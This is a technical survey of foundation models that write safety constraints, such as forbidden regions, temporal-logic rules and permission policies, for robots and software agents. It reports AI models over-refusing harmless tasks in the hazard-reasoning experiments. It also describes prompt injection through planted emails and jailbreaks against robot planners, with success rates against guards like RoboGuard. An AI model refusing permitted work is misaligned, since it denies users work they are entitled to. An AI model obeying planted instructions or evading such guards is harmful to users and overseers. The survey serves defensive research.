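# Using foundation models to write the safety constraints for other models

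## What it means for one model to write another model's constraints

Foundation models are large neural networks, trained on broad collections of text and often images, that developers adapt to many purposes. One recent use is writing limits for other AI systems. A language model, or a vision-language model that also takes images, writes a rule, a formal specification or a list of permissions that a robot or software agent must stay within. Researchers have tried this on robot arms, household robots and assistants that handle email and bank payments.

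A robot arm can carry a cup of water over an open laptop without touching anything, so a system that only avoids collisions would allow the movement even though water could spill on the laptop. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for such cases. Cameras record the scene, and perception software turns the images into a three-dimensional map with a label on each object. The system then gives a language model, GPT-4o, a short description of the scene and the names of the held object and a nearby object, and asks what would be unsafe. For the cup and the laptop, the model returns three constraints: "laptop, above", which closes off the space over the laptop; "laptop, caution", which slows the arm's approach to that space; and "constrained rotation", which discourages tilting the cup. Ordinary software converts these into mathematical limits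 on the arm's motion. A controller called a safety filter then checks the robot's commands 45 times a second and changes them as little as possible to keep the robot within a safe set. When the robot holds a dry sponge instead, it may cross over the laptop freely.

Limits like these are called semantic constraints because they depend on what objects are, not only on their shape. The example has three roles. The *constraint writer* is the foundation model that writes the constraint, here GPT-4o. The *constrained model* is the robot controller, planner or agent whose actions the constraint limits. In Brunke and colleagues' kitchen experiments this was a learned controller, though in their tabletop tests a person steered the arm remotely. The *enforcer* is the component that checks proposed actions against the constraint and blocks or alters any that violate it, here the safety filter.

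*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes the same roles in an office. An agent manages files and email for a user named Alice, who asks it to answer any urgent messages from work. Before the agent starts, a language model writes a permission policy that lists the tool calls the agent may make and the arguments it may use. The agent may send email only if Alice is the sender, the recipient has a work address and the subject line contains "urgent". It may not delete email, because the task doesn't require it. Plain code checks every tool call against the policy. Even if an attacker persuaded the agent to delete the inbox by hiding instructions in a message it reads, a technique known as prompt injection, the code would block the deletion.

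### Why people hand the job to a model

Engineers have written limits for software by hand for decades, which works well when a program has one fixed purpose. It is harder for a general-purpose agent, which has no fixed purpose. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, give the example of a tool that sends money. Using it is right when the user asks for a refund to someone who paid last week, but it is theft when the user has asked for a summary of the inbox. A fixed rule must either permit the tool, which allows theft during the inbox task, or forbid it, which prevents the refund.

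Tsai and Bagdasarian found both halves of this problem in a small test with 20 office tasks they devised. A fixed policy that blocked every action that changes anything kept the agent from finishing any of the tasks, because they all required at least one such action. A looser fixed policy, which blocked only deletion, let the agent finish about 12 tasks but didn't stop it from forwarding security messages when it followed instructions in a planted email. They describe the ideal remedy as a personal security expert who writes a new policy for every situation, and a language model as the nearest practical substitute.

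For robots, the difficulty is mostly the number of possible constraints. Brunke and colleagues' system considers twelve spatial relations, such as above, under and around, and one of their test scenes held 17 objects. That makes roughly two hundred combinations to judge for each item the robot might pick up, and the judgments can change with the item's state, such as whether a cup is full or empty.

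Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that having one language model restrain another may seem circular, but they argue that the two models work under different conditions. The constraint writer works from only the user's request and the tool documentation, so an attacker who controls a web page or an email cannot influence it. It also has one bounded task, whereas the agent may take dozens of steps, during which it can drift or improvise. These differences address attackers and drift but not misconceptions that both models share, and the same model filled both roles in each of their test runs.

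### From hand-written limits to generated ones

In earlier systems, people chose the limits. In *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023), a person stated each limit in English, such as "never pick up phone". GPT-4 translated the sentence into linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for describing the order of events, and an expert checked the result. Software then compiled the formulas into an automaton, a mechanism that keeps track of what has happened and what may still follow. The system blocked any step that would break a limit and gave the robot's planner the reason, so that the planner could look for another plan.

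Yang and colleagues tested this in simulated homes, with one to five limits per task. A planner that only had the limits in its prompt stayed within them in 56% of runs. With the safety chip and unchecked translations, the figure was 84% for tasks about moving between rooms and 94% for tasks that also involved handling objects. With expert-checked formulas, it was 100% for both. The 100% is less remarkable than it looks, because the checked formulas also defined what counted as a violation, and the simulator supplied a perfect record of where everything was. The gap between checked and unchecked formulas is more informative, because it measures the effect of mistranslation. Mistranslation also kept the robot from finishing tasks. It completed 98% of tasks with checked formulas, but with unchecked ones it completed only 76% of the movement tasks and 88% of those that also involved objects.

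Google DeepMind's *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) ran 53 robots over seven months in four office buildings, with language models proposing tasks for the robots to try. The team wrote a "robot constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language. Some rules adapted Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Others were practical and ruled out tasks involving people or animals, anything heavier than a book, or electrical objects such as a computer or tablet. The rules went into the prompts of both the language model that proposed tasks and the language model that enforced the rules by accepting or rejecting those tasks.

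In scenes that the team had deliberately stocked with sharp items, lifelike toy animals and people, 18% of proposed tasks were safe and feasible without the rules or the filter, compared with 83% with the rules at both steps. In ordinary scenes, 31 of 259 proposed tasks needed to be rejected. The filtering model caught 17 of them, and human operators rejected the other 14. Ahn and colleagues warned that putting rules in a prompt does not guarantee that a model will follow them, and they kept force limits, an emergency stop and human supervision in place.

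The rule about electrical objects also shows a weakness of fixed lists. Read literally, it stops a robot from closing a laptop's lid, which is usually harmless. It is also unclear whether the rule covers carrying a cup of water over a laptop, since the robot never touches the laptop. Generated constraints replace the general rule with one specific to the cup and laptop in the scene.

### How the systems differ

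When one model writes another's constraints, designers must decide what the first model reads, when it writes, what form the constraints take, and what kind of component enforces them.

A model that reads more can usually write a better-fitting constraint, but this also gives an attacker more places to hide instructions. If the constraint writer in Alice's office can see the company's list of email addresses, it can restrict the agent to her own team; otherwise it has to allow any address at the company. But a long email address could contain a malicious instruction. Tsai and Bagdasarian therefore ask developers to specify a trusted context, the information that the constraint writer may read because an attacker presumably cannot alter it. Other designs give the writer different inputs. The pipeline in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses an organisation's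 written policy documents along with the agent's prompts and tool descriptions. For a mobile robot, *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) gives the model a general prompt and the camera image, but withholds distances and speeds, which the safety filter handles.

How often the model writes constraints varies from once to continually. A model can turn policy documents into standing rules. The office systems write one policy per task, and Brunke and colleagues' system writes one set of limits for each scene and held object. The mobile robot's model processes new camera frames as the robot drives and estimates how much extra caution the scene warrants. Because the model is much slower than the control loop, the robot uses the latest estimate until a new one arrives, and a cap based on geometry and speed prevents a late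 or faulty estimate from making it drive with too little caution.

A model that writes constraints early does so without the information the agent will later find. For example, if a user asks an agent to do everything on an online to-do list, no one can write a tight policy until the agent has fetched the list. Tiffany and colleagues leave that part of the policy blank and call the constraint-writing model again once the list is available. This lets anyone who can edit the list influence the policy, although they could also just add malicious tasks to the list.

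The constraint a model writes may be a forbidden region, a degree of caution, a pattern that a tool's arguments must match, a temporal formula or a sentence of English. English can express the widest range of constraints but is the hardest to check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends translating natural-language requirements into formal policies that grant only the privileges a task needs, and using a deterministic monitor to apply them. It also concedes that words such as "sensitive" and "harmful" depend on context in ways that formal policy languages cannot express.

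Most of the newer systems enforce constraints with ordinary software. *ActPlane* (2026) places the enforcer in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviours that otherwise occurred on a benchmark of 361 personal-assistant tasks. Other designs combine ordinary software with a language model. Tiffany and colleagues' code checks the order and arguments of tool calls, and occasionally queries a language model on a narrow question, such as whether an outgoing email faithfully summarises a document. If the model wrongly answers "yes", the code still blocks anything it forbids.

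### Missing and surplus constraints

Software that applies a rule exactly will also apply any mistakes in it, so it matters a lot whether the constraint writer produced the right limits. Suppose that carrying the cup across a crowded table requires four limits: keep out of the space above the laptop, keep out of the space above an open book, slow down near the laptop, and hold the cup upright. The constraint writer produces five. Three are the required limits about the laptop and the book, and the other two forbid passing over a sponge and an empty plate, which isn't necessary. The requirement to hold the cup upright is missing.

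The limit about holding the cup upright is a *missing constraint*, one that is needed but that the writer did not generate. The limits about the sponge and the plate are *surplus constraints*, which the writer generated but which are not needed. *Precision* is the share of generated constraints that are correct, here three out of five, or 60%. *Recall* is the share of needed constraints that the writer generated, here three out of four, or 75%.

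On a test set of more than 50 semantic constraints, GPT-4o reached 99% recall and 60% precision with the better of Brunke and colleagues' two prompting methods. It missed almost none of the constraints it should have written, but two in five of those it wrote were unnecessary. Both figures matter, because a model that forbids everything has perfect recall. For a robot arm, an unnecessary constraint is usually a less serious error than a missing one, since the first often only forces a detour and the second can lead to a ruined laptop. Enough unnecessary constraints, though, will block every path and prevent the robot from doing its job.

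Permission policies list what an agent may do and forbid everything else, so a permission that is too broad amounts to a missing constraint, and one that is too narrow amounts to a surplus constraint. Tiffany and colleagues found both errors in policies written by models from 2026. One policy specified which payment the agent could edit but did not restrict the new recipient. Another required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

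### Reading a temporal-logic rule

Many constraints govern the order of actions rather than single actions. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) systematically reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and found that temporal logic was the most common formal basis, used in 13 of them. Formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL) use a few operators to join simple statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the robot is holding the phone". The examples below are based on Yang and colleagues' household rules.

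| Operator | Meaning | Rule in English | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ! | not | The robot is not holding the phone | ! is_grabbed(phone) |
| G | always | Never pick up the phone | G ! is_grabbed(phone) |
| F | eventually | Put the mail on the office table at some point | F is_on(mail, office_table) |
| U | until | Leave the pie alone until the salmon is in the freezer, and do put the salmon there | ! is_grabbed(pie) U is_in(salmon, freezer) |
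| W | weak until | Stay away from the bedside table unless you have first been to the bookshelf | ! agent_at(bedside_table) W agent_at(book_shelf) |

The operators can be nested, so "If you have put the book on the shelf, you must go to the television later" becomes G (is_on(book, book_shelf) → F agent_at(television)), where the arrow means "if … then".

U and W both forbid the first thing until the second has happened, but U also requires the second thing to happen eventually. A robot that touches neither pie nor salmon all day therefore breaks the U version of the rule but satisfies the W version. The English phrase "don't do this before that" doesn't show which version is meant, and Yang and colleagues' own examples translate it with U in one place and W in another. If the person meant only to protect the pie, the U version adds an unintended requirement to put the salmon away.

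A syntax checker would pass either formula. Dantas and colleagues consider this gap between form and meaning the main bottleneck in the field. They cite a benchmark on which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, translated English descriptions into a formal planning language. Its output was valid in form 96.1% of the time but correct in meaning 24.8%.

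## Turning a camera view into forbidden regions and motions for a robot

A robot arm's controller issues dozens of commands a second, each a list of joint speeds. A phrase such as "laptop, above" can't constrain those commands until software converts it into a region with edges and works out how fast the arm may approach them. The semantic safety filter of Brunke and colleagues shows each stage of that conversion. Later systems follow a similar outline but differ in how much they leave to the foundation model and how much people set by hand.

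### From depth images to forbidden shapes

The system begins with 50 to 200 images from a depth camera, which records each point's colour and distance. One model divides each image into objects, and another, called CLIP, turns each piece into a list of numbers that software can compare with text. The software then merges pieces from different viewpoints that lie in the same place and look alike, producing a cloud of 3D points for each object. It gives each cloud the best-matching name from a fixed list of 200 categories, so an object that isn't on the list gets the name of something similar. The language model reasons about these names without seeing the objects.

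For each object in the scene, the prompt contains the scene description, the names of that object and the held item, and some worked examples. The system asks whether each of the twelve spatial relations is unsafe, whether the robot should take extra care near the object, and whether the held item may rotate freely. It asks each question about a spatial relation several times and takes the majority answer.

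GPT-4o chooses from a fixed set of options to decide which relations are unsafe, where caution applies and whether to restrict rotation. The researchers set those options in advance, along with all the distances, speeds and angles.

To convert "above" into a region, the software copies the laptop's points, moves the copy up beyond the robot's reach, and fits a smooth closed surface around the original points and the copy. The surface is a superquadric, a type of shape that includes ellipsoids and rounded boxes. For an open laptop, the software uses one superquadric for the keyboard and another for the screen, because a single one would fit the bent outline poorly.

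Each surface has a function g(x), where x is the gripper's position. The function is below 1 inside the surface, 1 on it and above 1 outside. The function h(x) = g(x) − 1 is therefore positive where the gripper may go, zero on the surface and negative in the forbidden region.

### How a barrier function slows the arm

The function h is a *control barrier function* if, wherever the robot is, it has some command available that satisfies

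dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes as the robot moves. The designer chooses the function α, which must equal zero when h is zero and grow as h grows. The condition lets h fall quickly when the robot is far from the forbidden region, only slowly when it is close, and not at all at the edge. A robot that starts outside the region and always satisfies the condition therefore never enters it.

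In a demonstration of caution, Brunke and colleagues used α(h) = h² for normal movement and α(h) = ¼h² for cautious movement. Suppose the robot is carrying the cup sideways towards the closed-off column above the laptop. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the column be 40 cm wide with a rounded profile, so that h = (d/20)² − 1, where d is the distance in centimetres from the gripper to the column's centre. (The dimensions are invented for this example, but the two versions of α are the published ones.)

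When the gripper is 10 cm from the edge, d is 30 and h is 1.25. The normal setting lets h fall by at most 1.25², or about 1.56, per second. Each centimetre per second of approach reduces h by 0.15 per second, so the cup may approach at up to 10.4 cm per second. With the cautious setting, h may fall by only 0.39 per second, so the speed limit is 2.6 cm per second.

| Distance to the edge | h | Fastest normal approach | Fastest cautious approach |
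|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 1.25 | 10.4 cm/s | 2.6 cm/s |
| 5 cm | 0.56 | 2.5 cm/s | 0.6 cm/s |
| 2 cm | 0.21 | 0.4 cm/s | 0.1 cm/s |
| 0 cm | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even at the fastest permitted approach, the cup never quite reaches the edge. If h starts at 1, it takes 9 seconds to fall to 0.1 in normal mode and 36 seconds in cautious mode. The word "caution" cuts the permitted speed to a quarter, a factor that the researchers chose, not the language model.

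### Finding the nearest safe command

A person or a learned controller proposes a velocity for the gripper, and software converts it into speeds for the arm's seven joints. An optimiser then looks for the joint speeds u that are closest to the proposed speeds u_cmd. It minimises

‖u − u_cmd‖² + a penalty for rotation

while satisfying the barrier condition for every forbidden region. Similar conditions prevent the arm from hitting objects or itself and keep the joints within their limits. If someone steers the cup diagonally, at 15 cm per second towards the column and 10 cm per second alongside it, the filter in the simplified example would reduce the first figure to 10.4 and leave the second alone.

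Brunke and colleagues included rotation in the quantity to minimise rather than among the conditions, because a strict limit could leave the optimiser with no permissible command. In their test, the gripper's median rotation speed was 75% lower with a cup of water than with a dry sponge. That should make spills less likely, but the mathematical guarantee covers only the forbidden regions, so the filter may still tilt the cup when the conditions permit few other commands.

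### What the experiments measured

Brunke and colleagues tested the written constraints separately from the robot's movements. GPT-4o reached 60% precision and 99% recall with separate prompts, each about one object and relation, but only 29% precision and 78% recall with a single prompt for the whole set of constraints. At these rates, for every 100 constraints a scene needed, GPT-4o would find 99 and add about 66 unnecessary ones with separate prompts, but find 78 and add about 190 with a single prompt.

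The better figures may overstate accuracy, because the researchers adjusted the final prompt until it reached the accuracy they wanted on their validation data, and they report no test on new examples.

A person steered the robot arm along 40 trajectories with each of three methods: no filter, a filter that only prevented collisions, and the semantic filter. The trajectories covered eight combinations of scene and held object. When the arm carried a cup of water among books, it was violating at least one constraint 70% of the time with no filter and 65% of the time with the collision filter. When it carried a lit candle near a laptop and books, the figures were 65% and 51%. With the semantic filter, it violated no constraints in any of the 40 trajectories.

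However, the researchers counted violations only of the constraints that the system itself had generated. The count of zero shows that the optimiser satisfied those constraints, but it doesn't measure whether they were the right ones. If GPT-4o had failed to mention the laptop, a robot could have carried water over it and still had a perfect score. Some of the "violations" without the filter may also have been harmless movements that broke an unnecessary constraint. The 99% recall is therefore a better guide to how often the robot would lack a constraint it needs, and even a small rate of missing constraints matters over many situations.

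The filter may also help when people steer a robot to produce examples for training a controller. In one such study, operators moving a bottle completed the task 132 times an hour with the filter and 120 times without it. The share of time in violation was 0% with the filter and 5% without. Brunke and colleagues conclude only that the filter did not slow the work down, and suggest that it could yield better training data.

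### Giving the model a picture and the task

A list of names omits much of what makes a situation dangerous, including what the robot is trying to do. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a vision-language model the camera image and the instruction. The model first decides whether the robot should refuse the task. Putting a metal cup in a microwave is dangerous whichever path the arm takes, so no forbidden region would make it safe. If the task is acceptable, the model names pairs of objects and, for each pair, one of five relations to avoid. It does this by calling a predefined function, such as "avoid above" with a cup and a laptop as inputs.

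Software then locates the objects, extends the laptop's points upwards and blurs them into a continuous field of risk. A steering rule bends the arm's path around the high-risk area. People still set the five relations, the height of the region and how far its influence spreads.

The image and the functions both reduced unnecessary refusals. In simulation with GPT-4o, every version of the system refused all 96 tasks that it should have refused, but most versions also refused many acceptable ones. A version that worked from a written description of the scene refused 83 of 93 tasks with an avoidable hazard and 58 of 90 harmless tasks. Replacing the description with the image reduced these refusals only to 78 and 49, while adding functions to the description reduced them to 24 and 30. With both the image and the functions, the system refused none of the acceptable tasks.

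Sosa Guzmán and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with newer models. The table shows four of the seven they tested. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are high.

| Model | F1, plain prompt | F1, functions | Missed hazards, plain prompt | Missed hazards, functions | Wrong refusals, plain prompt | Wrong refusals, functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.8 | 86.2 | 25.0% | 7.5% | 79.8% | 0.0% |
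| GPT-6 | 93.4 | 96.2 | 2.5% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3 | 86.6 | 0.7% | 23.6% | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 6.3% | 10.8% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

GPT-6 did well with either method. Gemini 3.1 Pro found almost every hazard with a plain prompt but missed nearly a quarter when it had to use the functions, so an interface that helps one model can hurt another. Claude Fable 5.1 missed few hazards with the plain prompt, so its low F1 score was probably due to unnecessary constraints. These results come from a handful of tabletop scenarios, only three of which involved avoidable hazards, so they don't establish how the models would do across a household.

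The team used GPT-4o in its robot experiments because it was cheap and performed well enough with the functions. In simulation, the robot completed 81% of tasks without entering a hazardous region, compared with 52% using ordinary obstacle avoidance. The 81% average includes harmless tasks, and the rate for carrying a cup near a laptop was only 60%. On a physical arm, the system succeeded safely in all five runs with the cup and four of five with a dripping steak, while ordinary obstacle avoidance succeeded in one of five with each.

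### Filling in a template from a spoken rule

A person may already know what the robot should avoid, as when a nurse tells a delivery robot to be quiet around a patient's bed. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) presents a navigation filter for such instructions. GPT-4o translates each one into a template with fields for constraint type, object, buffer distance, maximum speed and maximum turning speed.

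Here, a person identifies the danger and the model fills in the numbers, within a template that the researchers designed. This is nearly the reverse of the robot-arm system, where the model identifies the danger and people set the numbers. The model has more to decide when the instruction is vague about what the robot should do. For example, it must turn "Fruits can fall from the trees" into an area to avoid or a speed limit.

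Once the template is complete, the robot finds the object in its camera images and adds it to a map. Software computes a safety margin from the distance to the forbidden area or from the gap between the robot's speed and its limit. The filter then uses predictive control, which means that it simulates possible movements a short way into the future before choosing one. It scores each sequence of commands by the smallest margin along the way, and searches for the sequence with the highest score:

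V = max over commands of (min over time of the safety margin)

The filter allows the robot's intended movement if it keeps a sufficient margin. Otherwise, the filter switches to the safest sequence it found. Another version considers only commands that don't reduce the margin too quickly and chooses the one closest to the intended command, much as a barrier function would.

Predictive control makes it easy to add new kinds of rules, because each needs only a formula for its margin. But the filter tries a limited sample of random sequences and looks only a short way ahead, so it can miss a safe movement. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the filter offers no formal guarantee of continued safety.

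They tested the translation step by giving GPT-4o 12 instructions five times each. It produced a correct template in 52 of the 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight. Asking is much better than making a confident mistake, but someone has to be there to answer.

In simulated homes and gardens, the robot obeyed every rule about no-go areas, about passing beneath objects, and about keeping a distance. It also obeyed the two vague instructions in all ten trials. It complied with speed limits and with combinations of rules in 93% of trials. A version that only avoided collisions complied with speed limits in 17%.

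Obeying the rules sometimes kept the robot from reaching its goal. It succeeded in 90% of trials with speed limits, 73% with combined rules and 60% with vague ones. Most failures were timeouts, which occurred when the perception software marked too large an area as forbidden or the filter kept overriding a workable route. The simulation supplied perfect positions and noise-free sensor readings. But a real robot in a cluttered office followed an instruction not to go under a standing desk, despite noisy depth readings and errors in its estimated position.

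### Naming an obstacle for a vision-language-action model

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot actions. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a filter called AEGIS that corrects those actions without retraining the model. A separate vision-language model, GLM-4.5V, uses the scene and the instruction to name the single most important obstacle, such as "red milk carton".

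The foundation model has no other role. A detector finds the carton, and software fits an ellipsoid around its 3D points. A second ellipsoid, whose size the researchers set, represents the gripper. The barrier function h is the gap between the two ellipsoids, and α(h) = 10h. The gripper may therefore approach at up to 1 metre per second when the gap is 10 cm, and at up to 10 cm per second when the gap is 1 cm. AEGIS only prevents contact, so it wouldn't stop a robot from carrying water above a laptop.

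Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark they created with 1,600 simulated episodes. The controller π0.5 avoided collisions in 17.1% of episodes on its own and in 68.9% with AEGIS. When the gripper could move but not rotate, the figures were 18.7% and 77.9%. With full movement, AEGIS also raised the share of tasks completed from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the robot knocked over fewer obstacles that then got in its way.

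A theorem in the same work guarantees that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the system has identified the right object and the ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the gripper. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to failures of those assumptions and to parts of the arm that the filter doesn't cover. For example, the software discards the farthest 20% of an object's points as probable noise, which can make the obstacle seem smaller than it is.

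Later experiments help separate mistakes in naming from mistakes in geometry. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) reran AEGIS with the correct obstacle label instead of the vision-language model's answer, and it avoided collisions in 73.0% of episodes. They also changed how they counted collisions and how often the controllers ran, so the gain over the earlier 68.9% doesn't measure the effect of better labels. But even with correct labels, more than a quarter of episodes still ended in a collision.

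Their own filter protects the whole arm and anything it holds from all the obstacles it can map, without using a foundation model to choose among them. It avoided collisions in 91.2% of episodes but completed only 55.5% of tasks, compared with 68.1% for AEGIS in the same tests. The two systems completed tasks without a collision about equally often (52.1% for their filter and 54.4% for AEGIS). Broader protection therefore led to fewer tasks completed with a collision and more tasks failed without one, which is usually a good trade near people or fragile objects.

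Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, found a similar weakness in AEGIS's coverage. Extending the protection from the gripper to the wrist and forearm reduced collisions with stationary objects from 31.3% to 25.2% of episodes. In a test with moving objects, replacing the vision-language model's object names with corrected descriptions left the overall collision rate unchanged at 22.4%. But in six of 624 episodes, the model gave the same plausible but wrong name, and the filter guarded the wrong object. This kind of error is too rare to show up in an average over all episodes, but it would recur whenever the robot met the same object.

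Movement is also a problem if a system identifies the obstacle only once, because its information soon goes out of date. Agarwal's filter tracks the object through the camera images. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly read the robot's target from the controller's own attention and treat everything else as an obstacle.

### Learning a filter that takes the rule as input

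The systems described above all produce something a person could inspect: a name, a relation or a filled-in template. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, instead train a neural network filter that takes a sentence such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle" directly as input. The filter is "latent" because it works on a foundation model's internal numerical representation of the sentence and the camera images.

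The network learns to estimate the smallest safety margin that will occur if the robot takes a proposed action and then acts as safely as it can. The navigation filter computes the same kind of worst-case score, but the network learns it through simulated trial and error before the robot starts work. If an action's score is too low, the filter samples alternatives and, from those that score high enough, picks the one closest to the original action.

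Here the foundation model supplies the representation but doesn't write the constraint. A person states the constraint in a sentence, and the researchers define by hand what counts as a failure during training. For the avoidance tasks, the robot fails if it comes closer than a minimum distance to the named objects, and the simulator can measure that distance exactly.

The filter had mixed results when it worked from camera images. In a task that involved moving a block past obstacles, it reduced collisions from 76% to 46% of episodes, but successful completions fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell from 84% to 72%, while the share of dirt the robot removed fell from 62% to 6%. The filter did better at enforcing the order in which a robot picked up three coloured blocks. Without it, the controller always broke the rule, because the researchers placed the wrong block closest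 to the gripper. With the filter, the controller followed the rule in 80% of episodes.

The filter also generalized only partly to unfamiliar objects. When Tabbara and colleagues had the block-moving controller head straight for the forbidden object, it collided in 26% of trials that used objects from the filter's training and 52% of trials that used new ones. The filter can therefore accept any sentence as input without reliably enforcing it. These tasks differ from SafeLIBERO's, so the figures can't be used to compare the filter with AEGIS.

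A vision-language model could in principle replace the hand-written definition of failure, which would let people train filters for spills and other events that are hard to express as distances. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven models on 500 images, half of which showed a violation. The most accurate overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56.4% of the violations, and GPT-5.5 recognised 52.8%. RoboBrain2.0-32B recognised 85.6% but reported a violation in 64.4% of the images that showed none.

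The test was hard because any movement of an object from its original position could count as a violation, and a single image may not show where the object started. Predicting that a cup could spill on a laptop takes general knowledge about water and electronics, but judging whether the robot has already nudged a bottle requires a precise comparison over time, which ordinary tracking software may handle better.

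## Writing temporal-logic rules for a robot's planner

Barrier functions and safety margins limit how a robot moves. Many robots also have a planner, often a language model, that chooses whole actions such as going to a loading dock or inspecting a crate. A plan can be dangerous even if the robot hits nothing, for example if the robot ends up parked across a fire exit. Linear temporal logic (LTL) suits rules for plans because its formulas describe sequences of actions.

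*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoboGuard, which checks each plan before the robot acts on it. RoboGuard is designed to handle both ordinary planner errors and jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to do things its developers trained it to refuse).

### From a general rule to a formula for one map

People give RoboGuard three general rules in English that don't mention any particular place. The robot supplies a graph that maps regions, the objects in them and the routes between them. A language model reads the rules and the map, reasons in writing about what the rules imply there, and writes LTL formulas. Ravichandran and colleagues call this model the "root of trust" and shield it from the user's prompts, so a jailbreak aimed at the planner doesn't reach it. They add that RoboGuard can take changes to the map into account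 because it runs in the robot's control loop.

Here is a small invented example in RoboGuard's notation. A robot is in a region called ground_1, next to ground_2, where a person is sitting. It has two actions, goto and inspect, and it can inspect things in ground_2 without leaving ground_1. One of the general rules is "Do not endanger people". The constraint writer reasons that driving into ground_2 could injure the person but looking from ground_1 could not, and it writes:

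G(!goto(ground_2))

Software compiles this ban on entering ground_2 into an automaton with two states, "safe so far" and "violated". The automaton starts in "safe so far" and stays there until the action goto(ground_2) moves it permanently to "violated".

| Proposed plan | Effect on the automaton | Result |
|---|---|---|
| inspect(person_1), goto(ground_1) | Stays in "safe so far" | Accepted |
| goto(ground_2), inspect(person_1) | "Violated" at the first action | Rejected |
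| inspect(person_1), goto(ground_2) | "Violated" at the second action | Rejected |

When RoboGuard rejects a plan, it searches for the plan closest to the original that satisfies the formula. For either plan rejected here, the replacement could be to inspect the person from ground_1 and stay there.

A list of banned places would work equally well for this formula. The automaton becomes more useful when order matters. Suppose the person leaves, and the constraint writer decides that the robot may enter ground_2 once it has checked that the area is empty:

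!goto(ground_2) W inspect(ground_2)

The automaton now needs a third state to record that the robot has inspected ground_2, because the action goto(ground_2) is a violation before the inspection and acceptable afterwards. Since the formula uses W rather than U, a robot that never enters ground_2 does not have to inspect it.

### What the theorem guarantees

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the plan RoboGuard passes to the robot satisfies every generated formula, whatever plan the planner proposes. This is a strong guarantee against a jailbroken planner.

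The condition is that φ defines what counts as safe. If the constraint writer overlooks the person, φ doesn't mention ground_2, all three plans in the table pass, and the theorem still holds. It also holds if the map wrongly places the person in ground_1. The formula would then keep the robot out of an empty region and let it drive into the occupied one, so one map error would produce both an unnecessary constraint and a missing one.

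Nor does the theorem protect the robot's usefulness, since a robot that never moved would satisfy any set of formulas that only forbid actions.

### How RoboGuard did in its own tests

The experiments covered seven harmful behaviours, each requested in ten phrasings, and three kinds of environment. GPT-4o was both the planner and the constraint writer. RoboGuard cut the share of attacks in which the robot carried out unsafe plans from 92.3% to 2.3%. The share rose to 5.2% against the attacker who knew most about the system. RoboGuard didn't reduce performance on safe tasks.

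The theorem implies that every plan that reaches the robot satisfies the generated formulas, provided the software works as the proof assumes. That includes the unsafe plans that got through, so the formulas must have lacked a constraint that the situation called for. The 2.3% therefore mainly measures omissions by the constraint writer.

In a separate comparison, safety depended heavily on how the model wrote the formulas. When GPT-4o reasoned in writing first, 4.3% of attacks led to unsafe plans. Without the written reasoning, 12.8% did, and raising the temperature as well, which makes the model's output more random, increased the rate to 25.7%. There were 70 requests (seven behaviours, each phrased ten ways), so these percentages correspond to about 3, 9 and 18 requests. These counts are small, but they rise sharply, and the enforcement method was the same throughout.

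Ravichandran and colleagues also tested RoboGuard on a physical robot. Such trials matter because a real robot's map depends on its own perception, and that map is the constraint writer's only source of information about the scene. A hazard that the cameras miss, or that the map labels as something harmless, won't appear in the formulas.

### Less favourable results elsewhere

Two other teams have since tested RoboGuard on tasks of their own choosing, and it did much worse.

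*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared six guards in a simulated household, using 300 unsafe instructions and five kinds of attack. With GPT-4o as the planner and no guard, 47.74% of unsafe episodes ended in the intended harm. RoboGuard reduced this to 23.85%, with a range of 15.77% to 29.35% depending on the attack.

RoboGuard never intervened in 82.05% of the unsafe episodes. Wang and colleagues suggest that it still prevented harm by making the planner try again, but that doesn't fit their definition of a bypassed episode as one in which the guard never stepped in. Harm also fell by about 24 percentage points, although RoboGuard intervened in only about 18% of episodes, and the fall exceeded the intervention rate for each of the five attacks. Either some interventions weren't counted or something else differed between the runs, so the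 harm rate is safer to rely on.

The type of task probably explains much of the gap between 23.85% and 2.3%. A formula that keeps a robot out of a region works well when the danger depends on where the robot goes. The household instructions involved fires, electric shocks and poisoning, which often result from what the robot does with ordinary objects. Given three general rules and a map, the constraint writer may not cover every dangerous combination of action and object.

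Writing the formulas also took time. RoboGuard added an average of 7.59 seconds to each safe episode, and safe tasks took 2.77 times as long as they did without a guard.

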